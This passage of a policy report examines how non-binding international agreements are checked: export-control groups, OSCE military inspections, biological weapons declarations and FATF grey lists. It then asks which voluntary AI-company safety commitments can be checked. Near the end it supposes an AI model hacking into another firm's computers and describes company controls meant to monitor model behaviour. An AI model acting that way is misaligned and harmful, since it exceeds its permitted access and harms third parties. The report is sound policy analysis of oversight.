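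These parallel controls avoid the veto on what to control, but they don't replace the rest of the system. Wassenaar's duty to report refusals covers only the items on its own lists. If Canada refuses to license a quantum computer that Wassenaar hasn't listed, the group's rules don't require it to tell Japan. EU members must by law consult one another before undercutting a refusal, but that duty doesn't extend to countries outside the EU. The governments involved may warn each other privately, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

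The Australia Group has the same consensus rule as the other groups but does not include Russia, and Brockmann judges that it has been the most consistent at agreeing on list changes. Agreement may also be easier because treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons. Even so, the group carried out no major reform in the ten years to 2025. Removing the most obstructive member would therefore probably help Wassenaar agree on list changes, but it might not persuade the remaining members to share their licensing decisions.

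Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) promise a "strong presumption of denial" for exports of missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and say they will make exceptions only on rare occasions. In September 2025 the United States announced that it would review exports of large drones in much the same way as exports of crewed military aircraft. It didn't need the other members' consent, because each member interprets the guidelines for itself. Other governments can see the new policy and will see many of the sales, but they can't easily show that the United States has broken its promise, because the guidelines don't specify how many exceptions count as rare.

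### What members can see and what outsiders can see

What a member must do and by when, the first of the five questions, varies from step to step. Members have fairly definite duties to require a licence for listed goods and to report refusals, though only Wassenaar sets deadlines for the reports. Few rules oblige a member to refuse any particular sale. The main exception is the full-scope safeguards rule, which is why 32 governments could agree so readily about Tarapur.

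Anyone can read a member's published export-control laws, and occasionally an export is something as large as a reactor, which is visible on satellite images. Licensing files are confidential, so other members see only what the member chooses to report, unless their intelligence services learn more. The absence of a report is therefore much weaker evidence of a breach than a reactor that has not been inspected.

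No group has an official whose job is to declare that a member has broken its promise. Members often complain privately. US officials estimated that their government sent about 100 diplomatic protests over sales to MTCR members in 2001, but the State Department couldn't tell GAO whether the sales had gone ahead. The groups publish their lists and guidelines but not their members' reporting records. When GAO published its count of refusal notices, it could name only the United States because the other countries' names were classified.

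## Has a non-binding consensus agreement ever allowed inspections?

Many governments in the export-control groups have accepted far more scrutiny of their military exercises than of their export licensing, under an agreement that is just as non-binding. Members of those groups know little about one another's licensing beyond what each chooses to report. But since 1987, each member of what is now the OSCE has had the right to send officers to inspect troops on another member's European territory, and the host may not refuse just because it dislikes the reasons. The rule first appeared in the Stockholm Document of 1986, and the Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 and last reissued in 2011, kept it and added to it.

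Governments carried out hundreds of these inspections over the next three decades. But the system could not stop Russia from massing troops around Ukraine in 2021 and 2022, although other governments knew the troops were there.

### How inspections got into a political promise

The 35 members of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which became the OSCE in 1995, negotiated the Stockholm Document between January 1984 and September 1986. Their 1975 Helsinki Final Act had asked them to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops, but compliance had varied "from spotty to non-existent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

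The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) records that the mandate for the talks required the new measures to be politically binding and to have "adequate forms of verification". Negotiators therefore didn't have to choose between a treaty with inspections and a declaration without them. They also avoided ratification, which the US Senate had never given SALT II.

Soviet consent was harder to get. The Soviet Union agreed to accept inspectors only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and he, his foreign minister and the Soviet negotiator had to overcome opposition from the military and the KGB. Robert Barry, the chief US negotiator, told Congress that this was the first East-West accord in which the Soviet Union accepted inspection of military activities on its territory. His testimony appears in *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (1986), by the Commission on Security and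 Cooperation in Europe, a US government body.

NATO also made concessions. It accepted higher troop thresholds than it wanted and failed to get aircraft from neutral countries for aerial inspections. Barry complained that a leak to the New York Times, days before the talks ended, had suggested that Washington would settle for Soviet aircraft, which meant the other side's negotiators could read his instructions.

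### From request to report

Suppose a government suspects that its neighbour is holding a large unannounced military exercise. Under the Stockholm rules, the government marks out an area on the map, states its reasons and sends a request at noon on Monday. The neighbour must agree by noon on Tuesday and let the inspectors in by midnight that night. It may dispute the reasons, but the dispute can't delay the inspection.

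The team has up to four inspectors, who may split into two groups. They bring their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones, and officers of the host state go with them. For 48 hours, they can search the area on the ground, from the air or both, and return to any part of it as often as they like. Their government then writes a report and sends a copy to every member.

The deadlines matter because a division with hundreds of tanks is hard to hide in a day and a half. The host also can't delay by disputing the evidence, as Indonesia can when a neighbour asks about a fire.

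The host can still keep inspectors out of military installations and other sensitive places, though under the text, governments should keep such areas small and not use them to hide an exercise. Events beyond the host's control (*force majeure*) can also prevent an inspection. No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state.

Governments could abuse that quota. If three friendly governments inspect a country in January, nobody else has a right to inspect it until the following year. To prevent this, members commit in an annex not to use their alliances to get around the system.

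An American team made the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. By the 2010s, governments were usually carrying out several dozen a year.

The 1990 Vienna Document also added a yearly exchange of data on forces and their equipment, which the Soviet Union had refused in Stockholm. Officers can visit the units in their barracks and compare what they see with the figures the host has already reported. Each state must accept one such evaluation visit a year for every 60 units it reports, up to 15 visits.

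### Staying under the threshold

The duty to announce an exercise depends on its size, and members lowered the thresholds as the Cold War ended.

| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days, for more than 25,000 troops | 42 days, for 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days, for 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
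| Invitation to observers | Voluntary | From 17,000 troops | From 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Inspections a state must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year, plus evaluation visits |

These figures apply to ordinary land exercises, and the thresholds for amphibious landings and parachute drops are lower. The Stockholm rules also banned exercises of more than 40,000 troops unless the government holding them had listed them in its calendar the year before. For exercises of more than 75,000 troops, it had to give notice a year earlier than that.

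A numerical threshold makes a promise easier to check, but a government can also use it to work out how to avoid the duty. The thresholds apply to troops in a single activity under one operational command. A government that sends out two forces of 8,000 under separate commands has 16,000 troops in the field and, on its own reading, nothing to announce. An inspector can count the soldiers but may never see the orders that determine whether they belong to one exercise or two.

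Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their joint Zapad exercise in 2017, 300 fewer than the number that would have obliged them to invite observers. Germany's defence minister expected more than 100,000. Much of the difference arose because Western governments counted other Russian exercises held at about the same time as part of Zapad, and Russia did not. For the 2021 Zapad, the two governments announced 12,800 troops in Belarus, while Russia's defence ministry put the total at about 200,000.

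Another gap, dating from 1986, covers exercises that commanders start without warning their own troops. Instead of giving 42 days' notice, the government only has to notify the other governments when the exercise begins, and it need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. The exception makes sense because armies need to test their readiness, but in February 2014 Russia announced a surprise exercise of 150,000 troops while its soldiers were seizing Crimea.

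Ukraine responded by inviting other members to send observers under a chapter of the Vienna Document that encourages governments to host voluntary visits. The OSCE said the visitors were unarmed and came to dispel concerns about unusual military activity. Thirty states sent observers. Ukraine had the right to invite them but no longer controlled the road into Crimea, and armed men at checkpoints repeatedly stopped them from entering. In April 2014, separatists in eastern Ukraine seized a German-led team that was there under the same document and held it for eight days.

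### What other governments knew before the invasion

The Vienna Document lets a member ask another to explain unusual military activity, and the other must reply within 48 hours. Many states tried to use this procedure over Russia's build-ups near Ukraine in April and December 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. Russia called the April deployment a readiness check and said it could move troops on its own territory as it pleased.

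On 11 February 2022, Ukraine made another formal request. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours and did not attend the meetings that Ukraine then called. Russia also turned away inspectors in the weeks before the invasion, citing the pandemic. Other governments had postponed inspections for the same reason since 2020, which made it hard to prove that Russia was acting in bad faith.

By then inspectors could have added little to what was known about the number of troops, because commercial satellite companies were publishing pictures of the camps. At an OSCE meeting on 18 February, the US ambassador estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine. That estimate included internal security troops and Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine, so we can't compare it directly with the threshold of 9,000 troops in one activity. But even a small part of that force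 would have exceeded the threshold if it was engaged in a single activity.

So the main failure was that breaching the Vienna Document had almost no consequences. In the inequality g ≤ q × L, q was close to one, as it had been for Russia's fuel shipment to Tarapur, but L was close to zero. A state that ignored a request faced another meeting, which it could also ignore. Governments later imposed heavy sanctions in response to the invasion, and they would have done so even if the Vienna Document had never existed.

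Detection did fail in one respect, because officers who count tanks can't see whether a government means to use them. French and German officials knew about the same build-up as the Americans, but many still doubted that Russia would invade. Inspections designed to reveal surprise attacks can therefore show that an attack is possible, but not whether it will happen. Russia's refusal to explain itself was also evidence, though weaker, because it had refused to give satisfactory answers in April 2021 and had not invaded then.

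Barry told Congress in 1986 that if inspectors proved a violation, he expected the response to be "something akin to" suspending other obligations under the agreement. Something similar happened after Russia stopped sending its yearly military data in 2023. The OSCE's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) notes that some members no longer exchanged military information, while others withheld it from particular members. This penalty is easy to impose, but it leaves all members with less information, including those that complied.

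It isn't clear that a treaty would have done better. Von Arx's *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* lists three key instruments of military openness in Europe, and the other two are treaties. One limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Russia stopped carrying it out in 2007 and formally left in 2023. The other let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left it in 2020, and Russia left in 2021.

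### Consensus to make the rules, but not to use them

Every member, including the Soviet Union, had to agree to the Stockholm Document. After that, any one government could start an inspection without a vote by sending a request, which the host had already promised to accept. If each inspection had needed consensus, the suspected state or any of its allies could have vetoed it.

This is the design's most useful feature for anyone writing a similar agreement. Governments may find it easier to accept inspections in general, before they know who will inspect whom, than to accept a particular team that is already looking for something. The promise is also mutual. The Soviet Union opened its exercises to NATO officers and in return got the right to inspect exercises in West Germany and Turkey.

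But the design protects only the rights that members have already agreed on, and changing those rights takes consensus again. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* describes that year's update as the end of an 11-year deadlock, and members have not agreed on another update since. More than thirty states later backed reforms that included lower thresholds for notice, but Russia refused to negotiate on them, much as it later blocked additions to the Wassenaar lists. The thresholds still date from 1992, when armies were larger and a force of 9,000 was a smaller share of them.

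A veto can also disrupt the meetings where members discuss what inspectors found. In 2024 one member, unnamed in the OSCE report, regularly blocked meetings of the security forum, even those with only standing items on the agenda. Several chairs held informal side events instead. Many of the forum's yearly military meetings did not take place.

The document remained in force in late 2026, but without Russia's participation in the data exchange, which matters most because Russia has the largest army in Europe. The OSCE described the overall rate of exchange in 2024 as high, but a high rate among states that don't fear one another is weak evidence that the system still works where it is needed.

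The OSCE has recovered somewhat. Its members had not agreed on a regular budget for 2024, when their most recent one dated from August 2021. On 27 November 2026 they reached consensus on a budget for 2027 (OSCE, 2026). Eight days earlier they had held a special meeting about who should chair the organisation in future (OSCE, *Chairman-in-Office Cassis convenes reinforced Permanent Council to discuss future Chair*, 2026).

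### Two more ways around a veto

The same organisation has also limited the veto in human rights cases. In 1991 members adopted the Moscow Mechanism, under which a group of states can send independent experts to investigate another member. In particularly serious cases, one state can start an investigation with the support of only nine others, and the state under investigation can't block it. That state may appoint one of the experts, but the investigation goes ahead even if it declines.

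In 2018, sixteen states used the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism over reports of torture and killings in the Russian republic of Chechnya. Russia appointed no expert and refused to let in the investigator, the Austrian law professor Wolfgang Benedek. He interviewed victims and witnesses elsewhere, studied other evidence, and within weeks published a report confirming grave abuses. His findings would have been stronger if he had seen the places of detention. Still, the mechanism produced a public verdict by a named outsider, which the Vienna Document does not provide.

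"Consensus minus one" goes further, because it lets members act against one of their own without its consent. In January 1992, they agreed to allow this when a state committed "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments, but only for political steps outside that state's territory. In July they used the rule to suspend Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia.

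The suspension ended CSCE monitoring in Kosovo and two other regions of Yugoslavia. In 1993 the government in Belgrade refused to let the monitors stay unless it got its seat back, and members kept the suspension in place. A penalty can therefore reduce the chance of detecting violations if the punished state controls access.

The rule also fails when the violator has an ally among the members. Suspending Russia would require every other member to agree, and Belarus would almost certainly object. That may be why members have not suspended another state since Yugoslavia, which had hardly any support left.

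### Declarations without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1986, the year of the Stockholm Document, its members agreed by consensus to exchange yearly declarations to build confidence, and they expanded the declaration forms in 1991.

Each government is supposed to file a return by 15 April. The forms cover high-containment laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws, vaccine factories and any past weapons programmes. In recent years, roughly half of the members have filed. A minority of the returns are public, and other governments can read the rest.

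From 1987, the Soviet Union filed returns that presented its military work as defensive, while it ran the largest secret biological weapons programme ever discovered. Western governments learned much more from a scientist who defected in 1989. American and British experts then visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991, under a separate arrangement, and saw equipment and test facilities that did not fit the official explanation. The visits helped because the experts could compare the buildings with what the Soviets said about them, but they knew where to look only because of the defector.

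Without such visits, a declaration is hard to test. Readers can't tell from the form whether the government has left out a laboratory. Even an accurate list shows little about purpose, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow a pathogen. Outsiders can sometimes catch an omission, for instance when scientists publish research from a high-containment laboratory that their government never declared. This would show that the declaration was incomplete, but not that anyone was making weapons.

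Members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, the rejection ended the talks before members had agreed to inspections, so no government ever gained the right to carry them out.

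The treaty's own complaints procedure has not made up for the lack of inspections. A member can take an accusation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022, Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine and asked the Council to investigate. The proposal failed because only Russia and China voted for it. Most governments had found the accusation baseless, but they had no inspectors' report to cite against it.

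### The five questions

| Question | Vienna Document | Biological weapons declarations |
|---|---|---|
| What must the promiser do, and by when? | Announce exercises above fixed thresholds 42 days ahead, send military data every year, and accept a quota of inspections | Return a set of forms by 15 April each year |
| What trace does the act leave? | Troops and heavy weapons in the field | Laboratories and equipment that mostly also have peaceful uses |
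| Who besides the promiser can see it? | Officers from other members, within the quota, and anyone with satellite images | Very few people, because nobody has a right to visit |
| Who declares the result? | No official judge; the inspecting government writes its own report | Nobody checks whether the forms are accurate |
| Does anyone publish the result? | Every member gets the inspection report, but the public usually doesn't | The UN office that collects the forms shows who has filed, and some governments make their returns public |

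Under the biological weapons arrangement, the only breach that outsiders can routinely establish is that a government has filed nothing.

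## How did non-binding money-laundering standards become costly to ignore?

A government that accepts the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the main international body on money laundering, has to show foreign experts its laws and how it applies them. Governments that file biological weapons declarations, by contrast, rarely have to prove that they are accurate. FATF publishes the results of its reviews, and a country that does badly can end up on a public list. FATF can't fine the country or freeze its accounts, but foreign banks may start treating customers from that country as risky, making their payments slower and more expensive.

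Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, when drug money was their main concern. A year later it published 40 recommendations on the laws and controls each country should have, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 members expanded its work to cover terrorist financing. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, describes it as a "soft law" body whose members have no treaty obligations. At the time, FATF had 39 members and a staff of 65 in Paris. More than 200 economies have committed to the standards through nine regional bodies, though most had little say in writing them.

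FATF decides by consensus, which at first made it hard to single out any jurisdiction. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, recount that early members could not agree even on a "white list" of countries with strong systems, so they relied on reviewing one another. In 2000 and 2001, FATF blacklisted more than twenty jurisdictions. It had removed them all by 2006 and then suspended the process, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) criticised it. The present system of lists dates from 2010.

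### How FATF grades a country

FATF calls its peer review a "mutual evaluation", and *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the process. FATF's staff set the dates with the country at least six months before the assessors' visit. Member countries volunteer the experts for the team, which usually has five, including at least one specialist each in law, finance and law enforcement. The country sends its laws and data, and the assessors can ask for any other document they think they need.

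They give two kinds of grade. The technical ratings, from compliant down to non-compliant, cover whether the country has the laws and powers that each recommendation calls for. The effectiveness ratings cover eleven outcomes, such as whether prosecutors actually convict launderers. A country with a model law and no convictions could do well on the first and badly on the second. (FATF's "effectiveness" is about how well a national system works, not about how much FATF changed it.)

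The assessors spend about ten working days in the country questioning its authorities. Members discuss the report at least 27 weeks later. In the meantime, the country comments on the draft, outside reviewers check it, and the assessors and the country meet to resolve what disagreements they can. FATF's plenary, the meeting of all members, decides the final text, which FATF then publishes.

A country with enough failing grades automatically becomes eligible for listing, as the political scientist Julia Morse explained in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. Members agreed on the threshold before they knew which countries would fall below it, much as the OSCE states accepted inspections before anyone had picked a target. If the country doesn't improve enough in the time it is given, FATF's plenary can put it on the "grey list" in February, June or October, and its government commits to an action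 plan with deadlines. Monaco joined the list in June 2024. By mid-October 2026, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026), FATF had found that Monaco had substantially completed its plan. FATF removed it from the list two weeks later.

FATF's grey list had 22 jurisdictions in June 2026 (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq had just joined it, and Algeria and Namibia had just left (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2026). On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and put Vietnam on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

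The separate "blacklist" stayed the same. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but to apply only stricter checks to Myanmar.

### Why banks act on the list

National regulators want firms to consider FATF's grey list, even though FATF doesn't ask for extra checks on customers from listed countries. In June 2026 the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encouraged firms to include the list in their risk assessments, while noting that FATF had not called for stricter checks. The US Treasury's financial crime unit gave American institutions similar advice in October, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

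Banks also have their own reasons to pay attention to the FATF list. National laws require them to find out who their customers are and to look harder at the risky ones. In her UCLA Burkle Center talk, Morse put fines for failures of this kind at close to $2 billion in 2021. A customer's country is one of the main things a bank looks at when judging risk, and the list is a simple indicator of country risk that it can enter into a risk model.

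Suppose a large bank earns $50,000 a year from handling dollar payments for a small bank abroad. FATF then lists the small bank's country, and the extra checks would cost the large bank $80,000. The large bank closes the account and loses little business, but the small bank may lose its only route for dollar payments. The large bank has raised L in the inequality g ≤ q × L without any government deciding to punish anyone.

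Banks in the listed country then have a reason to lobby their own government for stricter regulation, which banks seldom do. In the Philippines, firms that handle money sent home by workers abroad became important advocates of reform. Zerden notes that the government can't easily lobby FATF to lift the punishment, because FATF never ordered it. But members sometimes apply pressure directly. Turkey changed its policy after FATF threatened to suspend its membership.

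### Laws changed, but did money leave?

In 2001 fewer than ten countries had laws against financing terrorism, by Morse's count. That September the UN Security Council legally required every state to criminalize it, but many of the laws that followed had large gaps, and in 2009 only about 20 countries had strong ones. FATF issued the first of its current lists in February 2010, and by about 2015 more than 100 countries had strong laws.

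The timing suggests that the non-binding list achieved what the binding resolution had not, although the resolution may have made this easier. Countries had also received years of advice and technical help, so the timing alone doesn't show that the list was responsible. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, concluded from a statistical analysis that listing significantly increased the number of states with such laws.

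It is less clear how much listing costs a country. The largest estimate of lost capital comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). It uses quarterly figures from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. Since listed countries may lose capital for many other reasons, Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables and used a machine-learning method to select those that best predicted either capital flows or listing.

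Capital inflows fell by an estimated 7.6 percent of GDP over the period from three quarters before a country's listing to three quarters after, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 percent. For an economy that produces $25 billion a quarter, that is $1.9 billion less coming in that quarter. When the period was narrowed to one quarter on each side, the estimated fall was 4.8 percent of GDP. Part of the decline may reflect investors reacting to the country's problems before FATF announced anything.

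A reanalysis has cast doubt on Morse's estimate of the financial cost of listing. She found that cross-border bank inflows fell by around 15 percent in listed countries between 2010 and 2015. Case-Ruchala and Nance reran the analysis and noticed that it left out every observation with a missing control variable, which cut the number of listed countries from 47 to 10. When they dropped the controls to include all 47, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Dropping the controls hardly changed the result for the original ten countries, so the choice of countries seems to explain the difference. They also found no effect on portfolio investment. But without controls, their test shows only whether listing and bank flows moved together, so it doesn't prove that listing has no financial cost.

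Other results are mixed too. Kida and Paetzold describe a study of interbank messages in which listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments but sent about as many as before. Another study, of 38 tax havens, found little systematic effect. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports that listing was associated with worse economic and financial figures mainly between 2008 and 2015, and with some better ones later. It warns against treating either pattern as proof of impact.

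The newest estimate is probably the most useful so far. Lagarda and Verastegui, of the Inter-American Development Bank, studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, between a sixth and a third of the IMF paper's figure. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the date of publication, which a slowly worsening economy would be unlikely to cause. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss, perhaps because banks are slow to reopen relationships they have closed.

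Listing a country could also lead it to change its laws even if little money moved. A finance minister who expects foreign banks to leave has a reason to act before knowing whether they will. Case-Ruchala and Nance cite earlier work arguing that fear of financial costs leads important groups inside a listed country to support reform. If so, the threat could weaken once governments learn that the losses are smaller than they feared.

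### Paper laws, weak states and unmeasured crime

Governments may pass laws mainly to satisfy the assessors. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) considers two reasons a state might adopt such measures: to protect itself from the financial harm of laundering, or to respond to international pressure. A government that acts only under pressure has little reason to make its banks obey. In field experiments, researchers posed as customers meant to look suspicious, and banks were often willing to serve them. Banks in the leading financial powers were among the worst. Nearly 70 percent of the jurisdictions assessed by FATF had major or structural weaknesses in prosecuting terrorist financing, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*.

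FATF can reply that the nearly 70 percent figure comes from its own 2025 report, so its reviews identify countries that have the law but don't use it. Its fifth round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years, puts more weight on effectiveness, so countries should find it harder to pass with laws alone. The change also makes the grades more open to dispute, because assessors have to judge how well a prosecution service works as well as whether a statute exists.

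Critics also say the lists spare powerful countries. Afronomicslaw, a site on international economic law, points out that Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan are leading suppliers of financial secrecy and that FATF has listed none of them. None of the 22 jurisdictions on the June 2026 list was a FATF member in its own right. Lagarda and Verastegui found the losses concentrated in emerging and developing economies, where families waiting for money from abroad may be harmed by their government's failure to meet the standards.

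FATF has listed some friends of its powerful members. Morse counted at least eighteen official US allies among the listed countries, and Zerden notes that the 2022 list included Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. But politics and gaps in the process still affect which countries are listed. Afghanistan was on neither list in 2026, although officials the United Nations had designated as terrorists took control of its central bank after the Taliban returned in 2021, so a bank that relied only on FATF's lists would miss an obvious risk.

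The hardest objection to answer is that these reforms may not have reduced money laundering. Launderers hide what they do, so nobody has reliable totals from before and after. Zerden regrets that Morse's book includes no test of whether illicit flows fell, and Lagarda and Verastegui say their own results don't show that they did. Some money may have moved to cryptocurrencies or to informal transfer networks that banks can't see. There is therefore much better evidence that FATF changed laws than that it reduced crime.

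### What the mechanism needed

FATF's members first needed a common assessment method, so that a failing grade meant roughly the same thing in every country. The researchers who scored countries against the FAO fishing code had to invent their own method, which any government could reject. FATF's assessors also needed access to officials and records, which readers of biological weapons declarations never had. Finally, foreign banks and others outside FATF could act on the grades only because they were published, whereas export-control groups keep their refusal notices confidential.

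The last condition was a third party that could punish without losing much itself. Banks could do this partly because their own regulators might fine them for ignoring a risky customer, a pressure that an AI company's customers or investors may not feel. So the force of FATF's non-binding standards depends heavily on national laws that bind banks. The punishment also needs a target with something to lose. Iran and North Korea, which already had little access to the world's banks, have stayed on the blacklist for years.

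The five questions about checking can be applied to FATF. A country must pass specified laws and make them work, though firm deadlines mostly come only with an action plan after the country is listed. The laws are public, and applying them produces investigation files and court records that assessors can request. The plenary declares the result, so FATF has an official judge, which is unusual among the non-binding regimes. FATF publishes the reports and the lists, but the plenary meets in private, so outsiders can read a country's grades without learning how members bargained over them.

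## Which promises by AI companies are definite enough to check?

FATF grades every country by one published method. AI companies face no similar assessment, so anyone checking their promises has to start from the wording. Between July 2023 and December 2026, leading companies supported five sets of voluntary safety commitments. A few clauses are definite enough for anyone to check online, but most of these only require a company to publish a document. Most of the clauses that could stop a dangerous model let the company decide when they apply.

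### The White House commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text of their eight voluntary commitments, on subjects from cybersecurity to research on climate change. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023).

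The most definite clause requires a company to publish a report on every significant new model it releases. The report should cover the company's safety tests, the model's limitations and the model's effects on society. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, so they can check whether it has published a report. But the company may leave out results on dangerous capabilities if it thinks publishing them would be irresponsible.

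The companies also promised internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The text sets no minimum for the number of outside testers or the time they get. A company that gave one professor an afternoon with the model could say it had drawn on independent experts, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise.

It is unclear which models the 2023 promises cover. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the promises cover every leading model since. If it means the time of each release, a company that releases the second-best model in the world doesn't have to report on it. The examples favour the first reading, but the text gives no test for "overall more powerful",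 and a new model may be better at programming and worse at something else.

The clause on labelling AI-made images and sound sets no deadline for developing a watermark or similar label, and it covers only systems that a company introduces after developing one.

### Seoul: a deadline, and a limit that each company sets

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are also voluntary. The signatories were all seven companies from 2023, plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was on the list.

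AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In it, each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. This promise is very easy to check because the act is clear, the date is fixed and the evidence is a public document. Anyone could find out whether a company met the deadline without its cooperation.

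Readers can also check some of what a framework contains. It should set out thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them, explain how the company chose those thresholds, and give examples. A framework without thresholds would fall short, but a company could set them very high and still meet this requirement.

In the strongest clause in any of the five texts, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so the limit on dangerous AI is less firm than the clause alone suggests.

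Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each train a model and test whether it helps beginners make a dangerous pathogen. With either model, beginners complete 30 percent of the steps correctly. Alder's framework treats 25 percent as intolerable, and Birch's treats 50 percent as intolerable. Alder therefore has to add safeguards that reduce the risk, or stop, while Birch can release its model as it is. If both follow their frameworks, both keep the Seoul pledge, even though Birch has released a model that Alder's rules would forbid.

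Alder could also raise its threshold to 40 percent. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they say so publicly and give reasons. An AI company can loosen its own rule alone, whereas every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to agree before the group loosened its rule for India. The requirement to explain is still useful because critics can compare the old framework with the new one.

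Even with a fixed threshold, the company judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Under the text, companies should set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", and explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing risk. A company could apparently satisfy the last clause by saying that no outsiders are involved.

### Four layers of control in the September accord

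On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump at the White House. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI.

Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign the accord, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

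Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and ensure that models don't hack into or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
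3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The clause about hacking is unusual because a violation may have a victim outside the AI company. If a model breaks into another firm's computers, that firm may notice and publish what it finds, but it would still have to work out whose model was responsible. The AI company could also argue that it had promised to have good controls, and that one break-in doesn't prove it had none.

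For the other layers, the evidence is inside the company. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The accord also says that the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but people who have never seen an audit report would have to take that on trust.

### What the December deadlines added

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House published a list of deadlines, which Stan describes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The list names SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum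 internal standards for those controls in place and should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The 1 January deadline makes the accord considerably easier to check. In October, a company with no auditor could say it was still looking, but if it has none on 1 January, it has missed a date it agreed to. The roadmap is the easiest item for the public to check, since the company has to announce it. A company could hire an auditor or form a team without telling anyone, so the lack of an announcement by 1 January won't prove a breach. The board review is an even weaker commitment, because a company can aim to hold a meeting and then not hold it.

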